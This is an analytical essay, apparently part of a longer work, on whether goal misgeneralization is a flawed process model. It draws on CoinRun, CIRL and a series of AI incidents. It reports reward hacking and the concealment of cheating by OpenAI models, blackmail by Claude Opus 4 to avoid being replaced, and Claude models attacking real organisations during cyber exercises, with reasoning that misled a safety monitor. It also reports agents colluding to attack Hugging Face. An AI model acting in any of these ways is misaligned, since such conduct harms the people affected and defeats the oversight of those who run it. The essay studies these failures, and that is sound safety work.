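The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin seems to have made a mistake about what earned points, learning that it was the right-hand end of the level when it was the coin. On this view, its process model left out the feature that mattered or treated the wrong feature as the important one, so goal misgeneralization would be a flawed process model.

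Researchers often describe goal misgeneralization as a mistake about which features matter. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes it as a "misidentification of the state features that are causal with respect to the reward". According to *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the problem to models drawing incorrect general lessons from their training data.

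Others describe the same behaviour without mentioning error. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the CoinRun agent has learned a different goal, "go to the end of the level". *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects to the word, using primates as an example. Evolution selected primates for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, but a primate that wants other things hasn't misapplied a concept of fitness. Langosco and colleagues also mention evolution, noting that people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. People generally still care more about these things after learning how natural selection works, so by the correction test their indifference to fitness isn't a false belief.

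### The case for calling it a mistake

STPA gives the proposal some support. A process model that lacks a necessary variable is incomplete, and Leveson and Thomas also describe controllers that receive correct information but think it means something else. An agent that treats the end wall as the sign of success and the coin as irrelevant seems to fit these descriptions.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as a pair $(r, p)$, where $r$ gives the reward for each transition and $p$ gives the probability of each next state. By this definition, an agent that expects reward in the wrong place has a wrong model.

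To see what the agent could have got wrong, suppose it scores each situation by two features. The first, $\phi_{\text{coin}}$, is 1 if the agent has reached the coin and 0 if it hasn't, and $\phi_{\text{end}}$ does the same for the end of the level. The score is

$$\theta_{\text{coin}}\,\phi_{\text{coin}} + \theta_{\text{end}}\,\phi_{\text{end}}$$

The correct weights are 10 for the coin and 0 for the end. In training, the agent always reached both together, so weights of 0 and 10, or of 5 and 5, gave the same score on every level. According to the proposal, the misgeneralizing agent either has the wrong weights or has no coin feature to weight.

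But a weight might be a prediction about where reward will come from, or it might only describe how the agent tends to choose. The proposal therefore needs separate tests for agents that differ in what they represent and what they believe.

### An agent that doesn't represent the coin

A network trained only with the coin beside the end wall could learn to recognise the wall without developing a separate coin detector. If nothing inside the agent changes when the coin moves, its process model is incomplete by Leveson's standard, and the proposal holds.

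The missing variable might still not explain what the agent does. An agent might aim for the coin but be able to recognise it only next to a wall. When the coin moves, the agent doesn't detect it and heads for the place where coins usually are. Langosco and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that an agent might not recognise the coin in a new position. With a working coin detector, this agent would turn round and collect the coin, so its incomplete process model fully explains the failure. An agent that aims for the end of the level could gain the same detector and still run past the coin.

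The agent that turns round always had the assigned goal. It would count as goal misgeneralization under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* only if a little extra training could teach it to detect coins. Whether or not it meets that definition, the proposal works best for an agent whose goal was never wrong.

### An agent with a false belief about reward

Now suppose the agent detects the coin wherever it is, but falsely believes that reward comes from reaching the end. The proposal holds if the agent runs to the end because it expects reward there. In that case, it would go to the coin if its belief were corrected so that it expected only the coin to give reward.

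Both conditions need evidence, because an agent can run to the right without predicting reward, or predict reward without using the prediction. The agent's behaviour when the reward fails to arrive is one clue. The agent that followed a bad partner round the coloured spheres kept going despite penalties that it could observe. Ignoring those penalties would be a flaw in its process model by Leveson and Thomas's list, but that flaw would explain the behaviour only if the agent would have changed course after registering them, and nothing in the experiment suggests this.

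Another of Shah and colleagues' agents gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which gave no points but destroyed a monster on contact. The agent trained on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, so shields were useful. In tests lasting 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Throughout training it had received points for apples and never for shields, so information about which objects gave points was available. But training didn't have to turn this information into a belief, because an agent that simply favoured shields also did well.

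Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent is harder to classify. It received reward for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back faster when more of them were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping more trees always increased its reward. As it improved, it cut down nearly all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. They interpret the agent at its early peak as having a goal close to chopping trees as fast as possible. But an agent with the goal of maximizing long-run reward would also have cleared the forest if it falsely believed that trees grow back at a fixed rate. That agent would have an ordinary process model flaw, which information about regrowth would correct.

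### An agent that represents the coin and runs past it

An agent might also detect the coin, have no false belief about its worth, and make choices that don't depend on the coin. Then there is no variable to add or belief to correct, so the proposal fails. The nearest experimental example is the maze network that tracked the cheese but often went elsewhere, although the experiments didn't establish whether the network had any belief about reward.

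Saying that the agent has falsely labelled the coin "unimportant" does not help either if the only evidence for the label is that the agent ignores the coin.

### A policy trained without a model

An agent's design affects which of these descriptions can apply to it. The CoinRun agents were model-free, meaning they learned which actions to take without learning to predict the results. During training, reward made successful moves more likely. The finished policy only turns an image into a move, so it need not contain any belief about reward.

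Training also produced a critic, which does predict reward, but the actor chooses the moves, and the agent ran past the spot the critic valued most. Langosco and colleagues point out that a mismatch like this could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values. Correcting only the critic of a finished agent would therefore not change where the agent goes.

A model-free network might still contain something like beliefs and goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann note in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that such a network could learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly. They consider the extent to which existing model-free policies do this an open question.

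*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that part of this is unavoidable for an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. The proof recovers what the agent "believes" by giving it a choice between two goals. It can start with action $a$ and then make some event happen at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts, or start with action $b$ and make the event happen more than $k$ times. Its first action shows which goal it treats as easier. For example, if the agent has 10 attempts and picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is 6 but "at most $k$" when $k$ is 7, it is acting as if the event has roughly a 0.7 chance of happening on each attempt. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything and may act at random.

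This recovers beliefs about how the world responds to actions. In both papers the goal is a separate input to the agent, so the proofs don't show that an agent has any belief about what earns reward.

### A planner with a learned reward model

The proposal works better for agents that plan. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent that learns to estimate its current state, predict how actions will change it, and predict the reward in each state. Before acting, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to, adds up the predicted rewards, and focuses on the sequences with the highest totals.

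If developers trained such an agent on the usual CoinRun levels, its reward model might predict 10 points at the end of the level. The agent would then be acting on a false belief about reward. If an engineer replaced the reward model with a correct one, the agent would go for the coin.

However, replacing the reward model also gives the agent a new goal. Ngo and colleagues count a reward model as a goal when it has learned a robust representation of desirable outcomes, because it determines which outcomes the agent selects. Such a model both predicts reward and sets the goal, so, as with the thermostat's setpoint, the correction test can't separate the two roles. The agent's response to a failed prediction is more informative. An agent that reaches the end, receives nothing and revises its reward model is treating the model as a prediction. If its developers froze the reward model after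 training, the model will keep predicting 10 points there no matter how often the agent receives none.

Calling this fault a flawed process model could also lead engineers to make the wrong repair. Ngo and colleagues note that a better model of how actions change the world would usually make an agent more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

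### An agent that is uncertain about its objective

In one design, a wrong goal is literally a wrong belief. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The reward depends on parameters $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities by watching what the human does.

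Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. When the robot later acts alone, its best policy is to maximise reward as if $\theta$ were equal to the mean of its belief. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the CoinRun example, this gives

$$\bar\theta = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\theta, \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\phi(s_t)^\top \bar\theta\right]$$

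Here $b(\theta)$ is the probability the robot gives to $\theta$, $\phi(s_t)$ lists the features of the situation at time $t$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The weights $\theta$ record which features matter. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the end is worth 10 points and the coin nothing, and 10% sure of the reverse. Its mean weights are 9 for the end and 1 for the coin, so it runs to the end if it has time to reach only one of them. If the human convinces it that only the coin is worth points, it goes to the coin.

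In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples at $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$. The person makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1, so a person who thinks only about this turn will make two staples. A robot that expects this behavior, and began with no idea of $\theta$, concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It therefore makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person could have prevented this by making one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples. An analyst could describe this as a standard STPA scenario, in which poor feedback caused a false belief and a better demonstration would correct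 it.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve these games. In their larger problems, the human again taught through its actions, and the robot interpreted them as teaching. Such teaching can go wrong in more than one way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies agents that confuse what a human wants for its own sake with what the human wants as a means to something else. A cooperative robot that watched someone collect keys to open chests might conclude that the person valued the keys themselves, which would be another false belief about $\theta$.

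Two parts of the design remain outside the robot's beliefs about $\theta$. The first is the list of features, so if the designers left out the coin, no demonstration could teach the robot that the coin matters. The second is the robot's fixed aim of maximising the human's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want a robot to learn that its owner would like coffee without starting to want coffee itself.

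They also write that in AI, misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent", where the principal is the human. Their reason is that designers who could state the correct reward function could program it in. This is the most general form of the proposal. The later experiments on goal misgeneralization are evidence against it, because the agents learned a different goal even though the reward was correct. Developers who tried to train a cooperative robot instead of programming one might get one that has accurate beliefs about $\theta$ but a different fixed aim.

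| Agent | What a wrong goal consists of | Effect of learning that only the coin pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free policy | Tendencies to act, perhaps with no belief about reward | Possibly none |
| Planner with a learned reward model | A reward model that serves as both prediction and goal | Goes to the coin if the reward model updates |
| Robot uncertain about its objective | A false belief about $\theta$ | Goes to the coin |

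### Why "matters" depends on a goal

So far the proposal has relied on the idea that some features matter and others don't. But a feature matters only for a purpose, as an old result in cybernetics helps to show. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that modelling is a necessary part of good control. In their setup, the state $s$ of a system and the action $r$ of a regulator together determine an outcome, $z = \psi(s, r)$. They begin by calling a regulator good if the outcome always falls within a set $G$ of good outcomes. For a hunter shooting at a pheasant, $G$ contains the shots that hit. For the proof, though, they drop $G$ and define success as the lowest possible entropy:

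$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

Entropy measures how much the outcome varies, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

To prove this, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can pick one of them every time. The simplest optimal regulator is thus a mapping from the system's states to actions. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system only in this sense.

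This is much less than their title suggests. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) calls their claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about it. The theorem shows that the regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state and then acts on it, but the regulator doesn't have to do this internally. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. It proves a different result, that an observer can interpret an agent that performs a regulation task as having a model. An analyst can't determine what a controller believes from either theorem alone.

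Dropping $G$ matters most for the proposal. A gate controller that floods the houses in every storm always produces the same outcome, so the outcome's entropy is zero. Similarly, one CoinRun agent might always get the coin while another always reaches the end, and the outcome would have zero entropy by each agent's own measure. Both are "good regulators", but only the first needs a model that includes the coin, because its actions must depend on where the coin is.

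### Models that keep only what affects value

Grimm and colleagues make the same dependence explicit for agents that plan. A planner works out how good a situation is by looking one step ahead, using a calculation called the Bellman operator:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\,v(S')\big]$$

The policy $\pi$ supplies the action $A$, $S'$ is the situation that follows, and $v$ gives the value of each situation. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they give the same answer for every pairing of policy and value function in that set. Grimm and colleagues argue that differences between models should count only if they affect the calculations a planner will actually make.

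Suppose a tunnel leads to an upper room with probability 0.9 and to a lower room with probability 0.1. The rooms are equally close to the end of the level, but the coin is in the upper one. An inaccurate model gives each room a probability of 0.5. Leaving out immediate reward and discounting, the tunnel's value is the average of the two rooms' values, weighted by their probabilities.

| What the agent values | True model | Careless model |
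|---|---|---|
| Reaching the end (8 in either room) | 8 | 8 |
| Getting the coin (10 in the upper room, 0 in the lower) | 9 | 5 |

An agent that aims for the end and uses the careless model has a false belief about the rooms, but correcting that belief wouldn't change anything it does.

An agent with limited memory can also benefit from a model like this. In small tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, Grimm and colleagues found that value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict every transition, especially when the models had little capacity. They also suggest that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing system. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that such models can ignore parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

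An agent's goals determine how much its model can leave out. As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models remain value equivalent to the true model, until only the true model is left. An agent that sometimes had to plan to reach the coin and sometimes the end of the level would need to keep track of both.

A process model that omits the coin can therefore be complete for the agent's goal and incomplete for its designers' goal. An analyst can correctly report the omission, as with the braking controller that had no variable for the remaining runway, but the omission doesn't explain what the agent did. Saying that the agent didn't know the coin mattered assumes that it would have cared about what matters to its designers. An agent whose goal is to reach the end of the level isn't mistaken in treating the coin as irrelevant, so the proposal only redescribes the divergent goal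 as a mistake.

The maze agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line shows the same problem. Whether it chose wrongly depends on whether its developers wanted lines or yellow things, but the maze is the same either way, so the agent's beliefs about the maze are equally accurate. Only a belief about what the developers wanted could be true in one case and false in the other, and the agent may not have had one.

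### Goals as conclusions from training

The best reply is that the learned goal is itself a conclusion about the world. Training gave the agent evidence about what earns reward, and the agent's parameters contain the result, even if the agent can't state it. Leveson and Thomas count the gains of a PID controller as beliefs, although they aren't written as statements. If a gain that is wrong for the room is a false belief about the room, then weights that send an agent to the end of the level might be a false belief about the game. A belief can fit all the evidence so far and still be false, so the weights could be a false belief even though they fitted every training level.

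The reply has some experimental support. The agent in *CoinRun* learned to collect moved coins without new reward information, which suggests that its original problem was an ambiguity between two features that more experience could help resolve.

But a PID controller stores its goal separately from its gain, as the setpoint. An engineer who learns how strongly the room responds to heating can work out a better gain, because the setpoint still specifies what the gain should achieve. A trained agent may have no separate goal. If its weights alone determine what it pursues, no fact about coins implies that the weights should change. Further training changed the *CoinRun* agent, and it could also fix a gate controller that values only stored water. If every parameter that training can improve counts as a belief, "flawed process model" covers almost any fault in a trained system, and an engineer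 can no longer tell from the term whether to supply information or to retrain.

The proposal is more useful as a description of what went wrong in training. An analyst can record that the coin was always at the end of the training levels, and require developers to include levels where it is elsewhere. The developers should then check where the agent goes on levels where it has been shown to detect the coin, since an agent could pass a test of coin detection and still run to the wall.

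## Language models that knew what was wanted, and models that were mistaken

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can answer questions about what its developers wanted. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in a chain of thought. An analyst can therefore use what the model writes as evidence, along with its actions, provided that the writing reflects what causes the model's behavior.

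In 2025 and 2026, language models cheated on tests, blackmailed a fictional executive and broke into real organisations' computers. Some apparently knew that nobody wanted this, others were mistaken about the facts, and the hardest cases to classify involve both.

### o3 and the user's intention

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, a model from OpenAI, cheated on programming and research tasks. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, scores many of these tasks automatically. In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already worked out. It also stopped the scorer from measuring its real running time, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

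METR found cheating of this kind, which it calls reward hacking, in 0.7% of o3's runs on the HCAST tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the RE-Bench tasks, and o3 cheated in every run of one of them. The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have made cheating easier and brought it to mind. METR thinks it may have missed many cases.

To find out whether o3 had misunderstood the user, METR showed it one of its own plans to cheat and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" all 10 times. That isn't conclusive, because the question might have prompted a judgement that played no part in the original decision.

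In a second experiment, METR gave o3 the information in advance. It tried four additions to the prompt for a task called Optimize LLM Foundry and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

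Telling o3 not to cheat is close to a correction test for one belief, that the user wouldn't mind. If o3 had cheated because it believed this, the instruction should have stopped it. METR suggests that o3 might see the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, and concedes that the version about scientists was contrived enough for o3 to notice. But to blame the cheating on a false belief, an analyst would have to suppose that o3 read "don't cheat" as insincere. The people who tried METR's tasks seem to have understood what was wanted. They had a financial incentive to score highly, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

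So a false belief about the user's wishes doesn't explain most of what o3 did on Optimize LLM Foundry. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its actions matched what the user wanted. Those cases are undecided, because o3 might have stopped if someone had corrected it.

METR also describes a programming contest task in which the agent often assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, though there were none. A model that knew this would presumably not have written the code, so the correction test points to a flawed process model. That flaw explains why the agent looked for answers that weren't there, but not why it would have used them if they had been. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit.

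### GPT-5.6 Sol

A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test included over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR's post doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of cheating, but it does show how much the cheating affected the results. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

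There is less evidence about what GPT-5.6 Sol believed. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, and a model could do either without realising that anyone objected. The best evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol did realise is that it sometimes hid what it had done. METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's tendencies, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

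Concealment suggests that the model had a fairly accurate belief about what other people would think. But those incidents don't show what the model believed when it cheated on METR's tasks. METR thinks the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so some of the cheating could come from misunderstanding. A wrong belief about the rules seems unlikely to explain all of it, but settling the question would take an experiment like the one on o3. OpenAI had a right to review and approve the post, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

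### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of Alex, an email agent at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the system prompt (a model's standing instructions) gave Alex the goal of serving American interests. Emails then showed that the firm was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with a system that shared Kyle's goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

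The emails implied that blackmail was the only way to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asked it to work out which before acting. Over 500 runs, it said the situation was real in 21.4%, said it was an evaluation in 64.8%, and didn't commit to either in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it had said the situation was real (about 59 of 107), compared with 6.5% of the runs where it had said it was an evaluation (about 21 of 324).

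The scenario was an evaluation, so the model was wrong whenever it said otherwise. But the hazard is that a model might blackmail a real person, and in that case its belief that the situation was real would be true, so there would be no false belief to correct. An analyst who applied the correction test mechanically might miss this and blame the blackmail on the false belief, because a model that recognised the evaluation would probably have behaved better.

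The 55.1% and 6.5% also come from sorting runs by whether the model wrote that the situation was real, not from controlling what it believed. Something else that varied between runs might have made the model both more likely to call the situation real and more likely to blackmail. Anthropic adds that it can't be sure what Claude Opus 4 "truly believed", because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action.

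Explicit prohibitions are more informative. The researchers added rules to the system prompt against using personal affairs as leverage and against disclosing confidential information.

| Claude Opus 4's action | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmails the executive | 96% | 37% |
| Leaks confidential documents | 96% | 75% |

A rule like this is both information about what the company wants and an order. The fall from 96% to 37% might mean that Claude Opus 4 had learned something, or only that it gave more weight to something it already knew. The remaining 37% is easier to interpret, because in those runs the model had been given the rule and broke it. Ignorance of the ethics doesn't seem to explain other models' behavior either. Grok 3 Beta, a model from xAI, called blackmail "risky and unethical" in its reasoning before choosing it.

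However, the goal of serving American interests came from the prompt, so Alex was partly doing what it was told. In STAMP, this looks like conflicting instructions from above as well as a divergent goal. The researchers removed this complication in another version by giving the models no goal and stating that the replacement would have the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs.

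Even there, false beliefs may have contributed. Some models doubted that the new system had the same priorities, and some reasoned that the company would suffer without them because they had served it well. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behavior came from this kind of reasoning, from suspicion of the set-up, or from a desire for self-preservation. That version therefore doesn't settle whether the cause was false beliefs or a different goal, but the runs in which models broke an explicit rule are fairly good evidence that those models knew what the company wanted and had a different goal.

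The main criticism of the study is that its scenarios are artificial, which Anthropic acknowledges. The models had to choose between failure and harm, and the prompt put the affair and the replacement so close together that a model might have inferred it was supposed to use the affair to prevent the replacement. A model that is completing a story has a different goal from one that is trying to keep itself running. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agentic Misalignment* implements the test in the Inspect evaluation framework, which should make it easier for others to repeat and vary the scenarios.

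### What Claude took its targets to be

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case of real harm that a false belief seemed to explain. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the internet connected.

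The three models had different ideas about what they were attacking. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In all four runs of this exercise, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the registry was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of a staged environment.

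The third model, an internal research model, also treated the machines it reached as simulated. Later it noticed that one of them was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that this machine was real, and stopped.

Anthropic said in July that the models had mostly acted on a false belief about whether the environment was real, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This explanation fits STAMP well. The prompt, like the list that left off the Black Hawk helicopters, was an unsafe control input, and it led to a flawed process model. None of the prompts stated which systems the models were allowed to attack.

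By the end of August, Anthropic had become less sure. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* names two alignment issues alongside the operational failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. It also mentions an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access, so a false belief that there was no internet connection can't explain what it did.

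### Correcting the belief and running the model again

In a longer assessment in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It also disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which it had not yet studied in the same depth.

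The assessment includes the closest thing to a correction test that a developer has applied to a real incident. The researchers went back to a point in the record of a run, edited the evidence available to the model, and let it continue from there to see whether its actions changed.

| Model | What it took its target to be | What happened in the new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that the exercise included | With clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often |
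| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | With clearer signs of a real target, it behaved much the same; with unambiguous evidence, it stopped |
| Internal research model | Part of a copy of the internet | It usually continued the attack, although it had stopped in the original run |

A false belief about permission explains a good part of Opus 4.7's attack. The model assumed that the company was a permitted target, and correcting that belief made the attacks much less frequent. The belief isn't the whole explanation, because the model almost never questioned it and the correction didn't stop the attacks altogether. Anthropic emphasised a different belief in July, about whether the company was real, but the model already knew that it was. An analyst who checked only that belief would have found it accurate and concluded that the model had a divergent goal.

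The internal research model is harder to judge. In the original run, it stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, as a controller with a false belief and an acceptable goal would. Anthropic now suspects this was luck, because the model continued in most of the new runs. A false belief could explain those runs too if the model still thought its target was simulated, but if it had realised the target was real and carried on, its goal was also at fault.

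### Why Mythos 5 remains undecided

Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, so in one sense the result of the correction test is clear. If Anthropic had told it that the internet was real, the model would probably not have published the software.

But the result looks different if the correction supplies only what the evidence in the original run supported, that the target was very likely real. The experiment closest to this gave Mythos 5 clearer signs of a real target. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it acted much as before. In the original run, it had also noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

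A controller that stops only when harm is certain may be giving the harm too little weight, like the imaginary reservoir controller that undervalued the houses. Mythos 5 may be such a controller, or the new evidence may have barely changed its belief, even though its wording changed.

Anthropic found several reasons to doubt that Mythos 5's statements about the simulation reflected a settled belief. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. An analysis of its internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence.

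The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. According to *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company noze's summary of the assessment, these copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model recognised a real system in 1% of its actions, attributed what it saw to the simulation in 72%, and did not address whether the system was real in the rest.

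This shows that Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, but probably overstates the bias. Copies that saw only one result at a time would not have seen the prompt's false assurance that there was no internet access. That assurance was a legitimate reason for some doubt, though not for that much.

If the model did reach its conclusion because the conclusion let it continue, a divergent goal helped to produce a false belief. In STPA, the control algorithm also updates the process model, so biased reasoning is a fault in the algorithm that shows up as a flaw in the process model. Correcting the belief would stop one attack, but the same bias could lead to another convenient belief in the next exercise.

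Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. That doesn't rule out a divergent goal, because a controller's assigned goal includes its safety constraints. A model that pursues the data it was told to find but gives too little weight to the people it harms is pursuing only part of its assigned goal.

### Stated beliefs as evidence

The false statements about a simulation misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors as well as the July investigation. The monitor, which looked for reckless behaviour, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to rule out real harm. noze reports that the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to the chain of thought and about 50% without it.

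Sincere statements can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran newer models in it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour might be harmless, since nobody is hurt in a simulation, but it leaves open what they would do if they stated that a real system was simulated.

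In the blackmail study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it stated that it was in an evaluation. The difference may come from the apparent purpose of each test, since an agent that suspects its ethics are being tested has a reason to refuse, while an agent in a hacking exercise has a reason to attack. An analyst therefore can't assume that believing it is being tested makes a model safer or more dangerous.

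Stated beliefs are still useful when an analyst can compare them across conditions or change the facts behind them. The repeated "no" from o3 would be weak evidence alone, but o3 also kept cheating after METR told it not to. For Mythos 5, the stated belief conflicts with the effect of changing the evidence. The formal problem of inferring beliefs from choices remains when the agent can talk, because speaking is also behavior, and training may have shaped what the agent says for reasons other than accuracy.

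### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Earlier in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Their task came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged messages on a board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack.

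Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's programs can't be broken into in the specified way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required data without solving the task, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them if they did so. That belief was reasonable, because the instructions stated that other approaches would fail, but it was false. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check, and that the agents could have cheated successfully with the data they already had.

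The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to get around this imaginary check. METR concludes that they seemed to want mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

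The agents were therefore wrong about the scorer but right about whether anyone had authorised the attack. The correction test gives different answers for the two unsafe actions in this incident. If the agents had known that there was no check, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, so the false belief probably explains the attack. It doesn't explain the cheating, because an agent with accurate beliefs about the scorer would simply have submitted the data.

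Nobody has tested this by running the agents again with the true information, and the agents may have had other reasons to take part. METR notes that they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher told METR that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the roughly 1,300 records, although about 5% of the agents were running on that same model. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing, so its summaries may be too charitable.

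There is some reason to take the agents' written reasoning seriously. Many of them wanted to alter the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but METR saw no sign that they wanted to alter their chains of thought, where they discussed the plan openly.

Even if METR's account of the motive is right, it would be a mistake to base a safety requirement on the false belief alone. The usual remedy for a flawed process model is better information, which here would mean telling the agents how the scorer worked. That might have spared Hugging Face, but the agents would also have learned that their original plan to cheat would succeed.

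## When the flawed process model belongs to the people overseeing the AI

An AI system that controls something is also part of the process its developers and operators control, and they have beliefs about it. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, anyone at OpenAI who still thought the agents were isolated had a flawed process model, whatever the agents believed or wanted.

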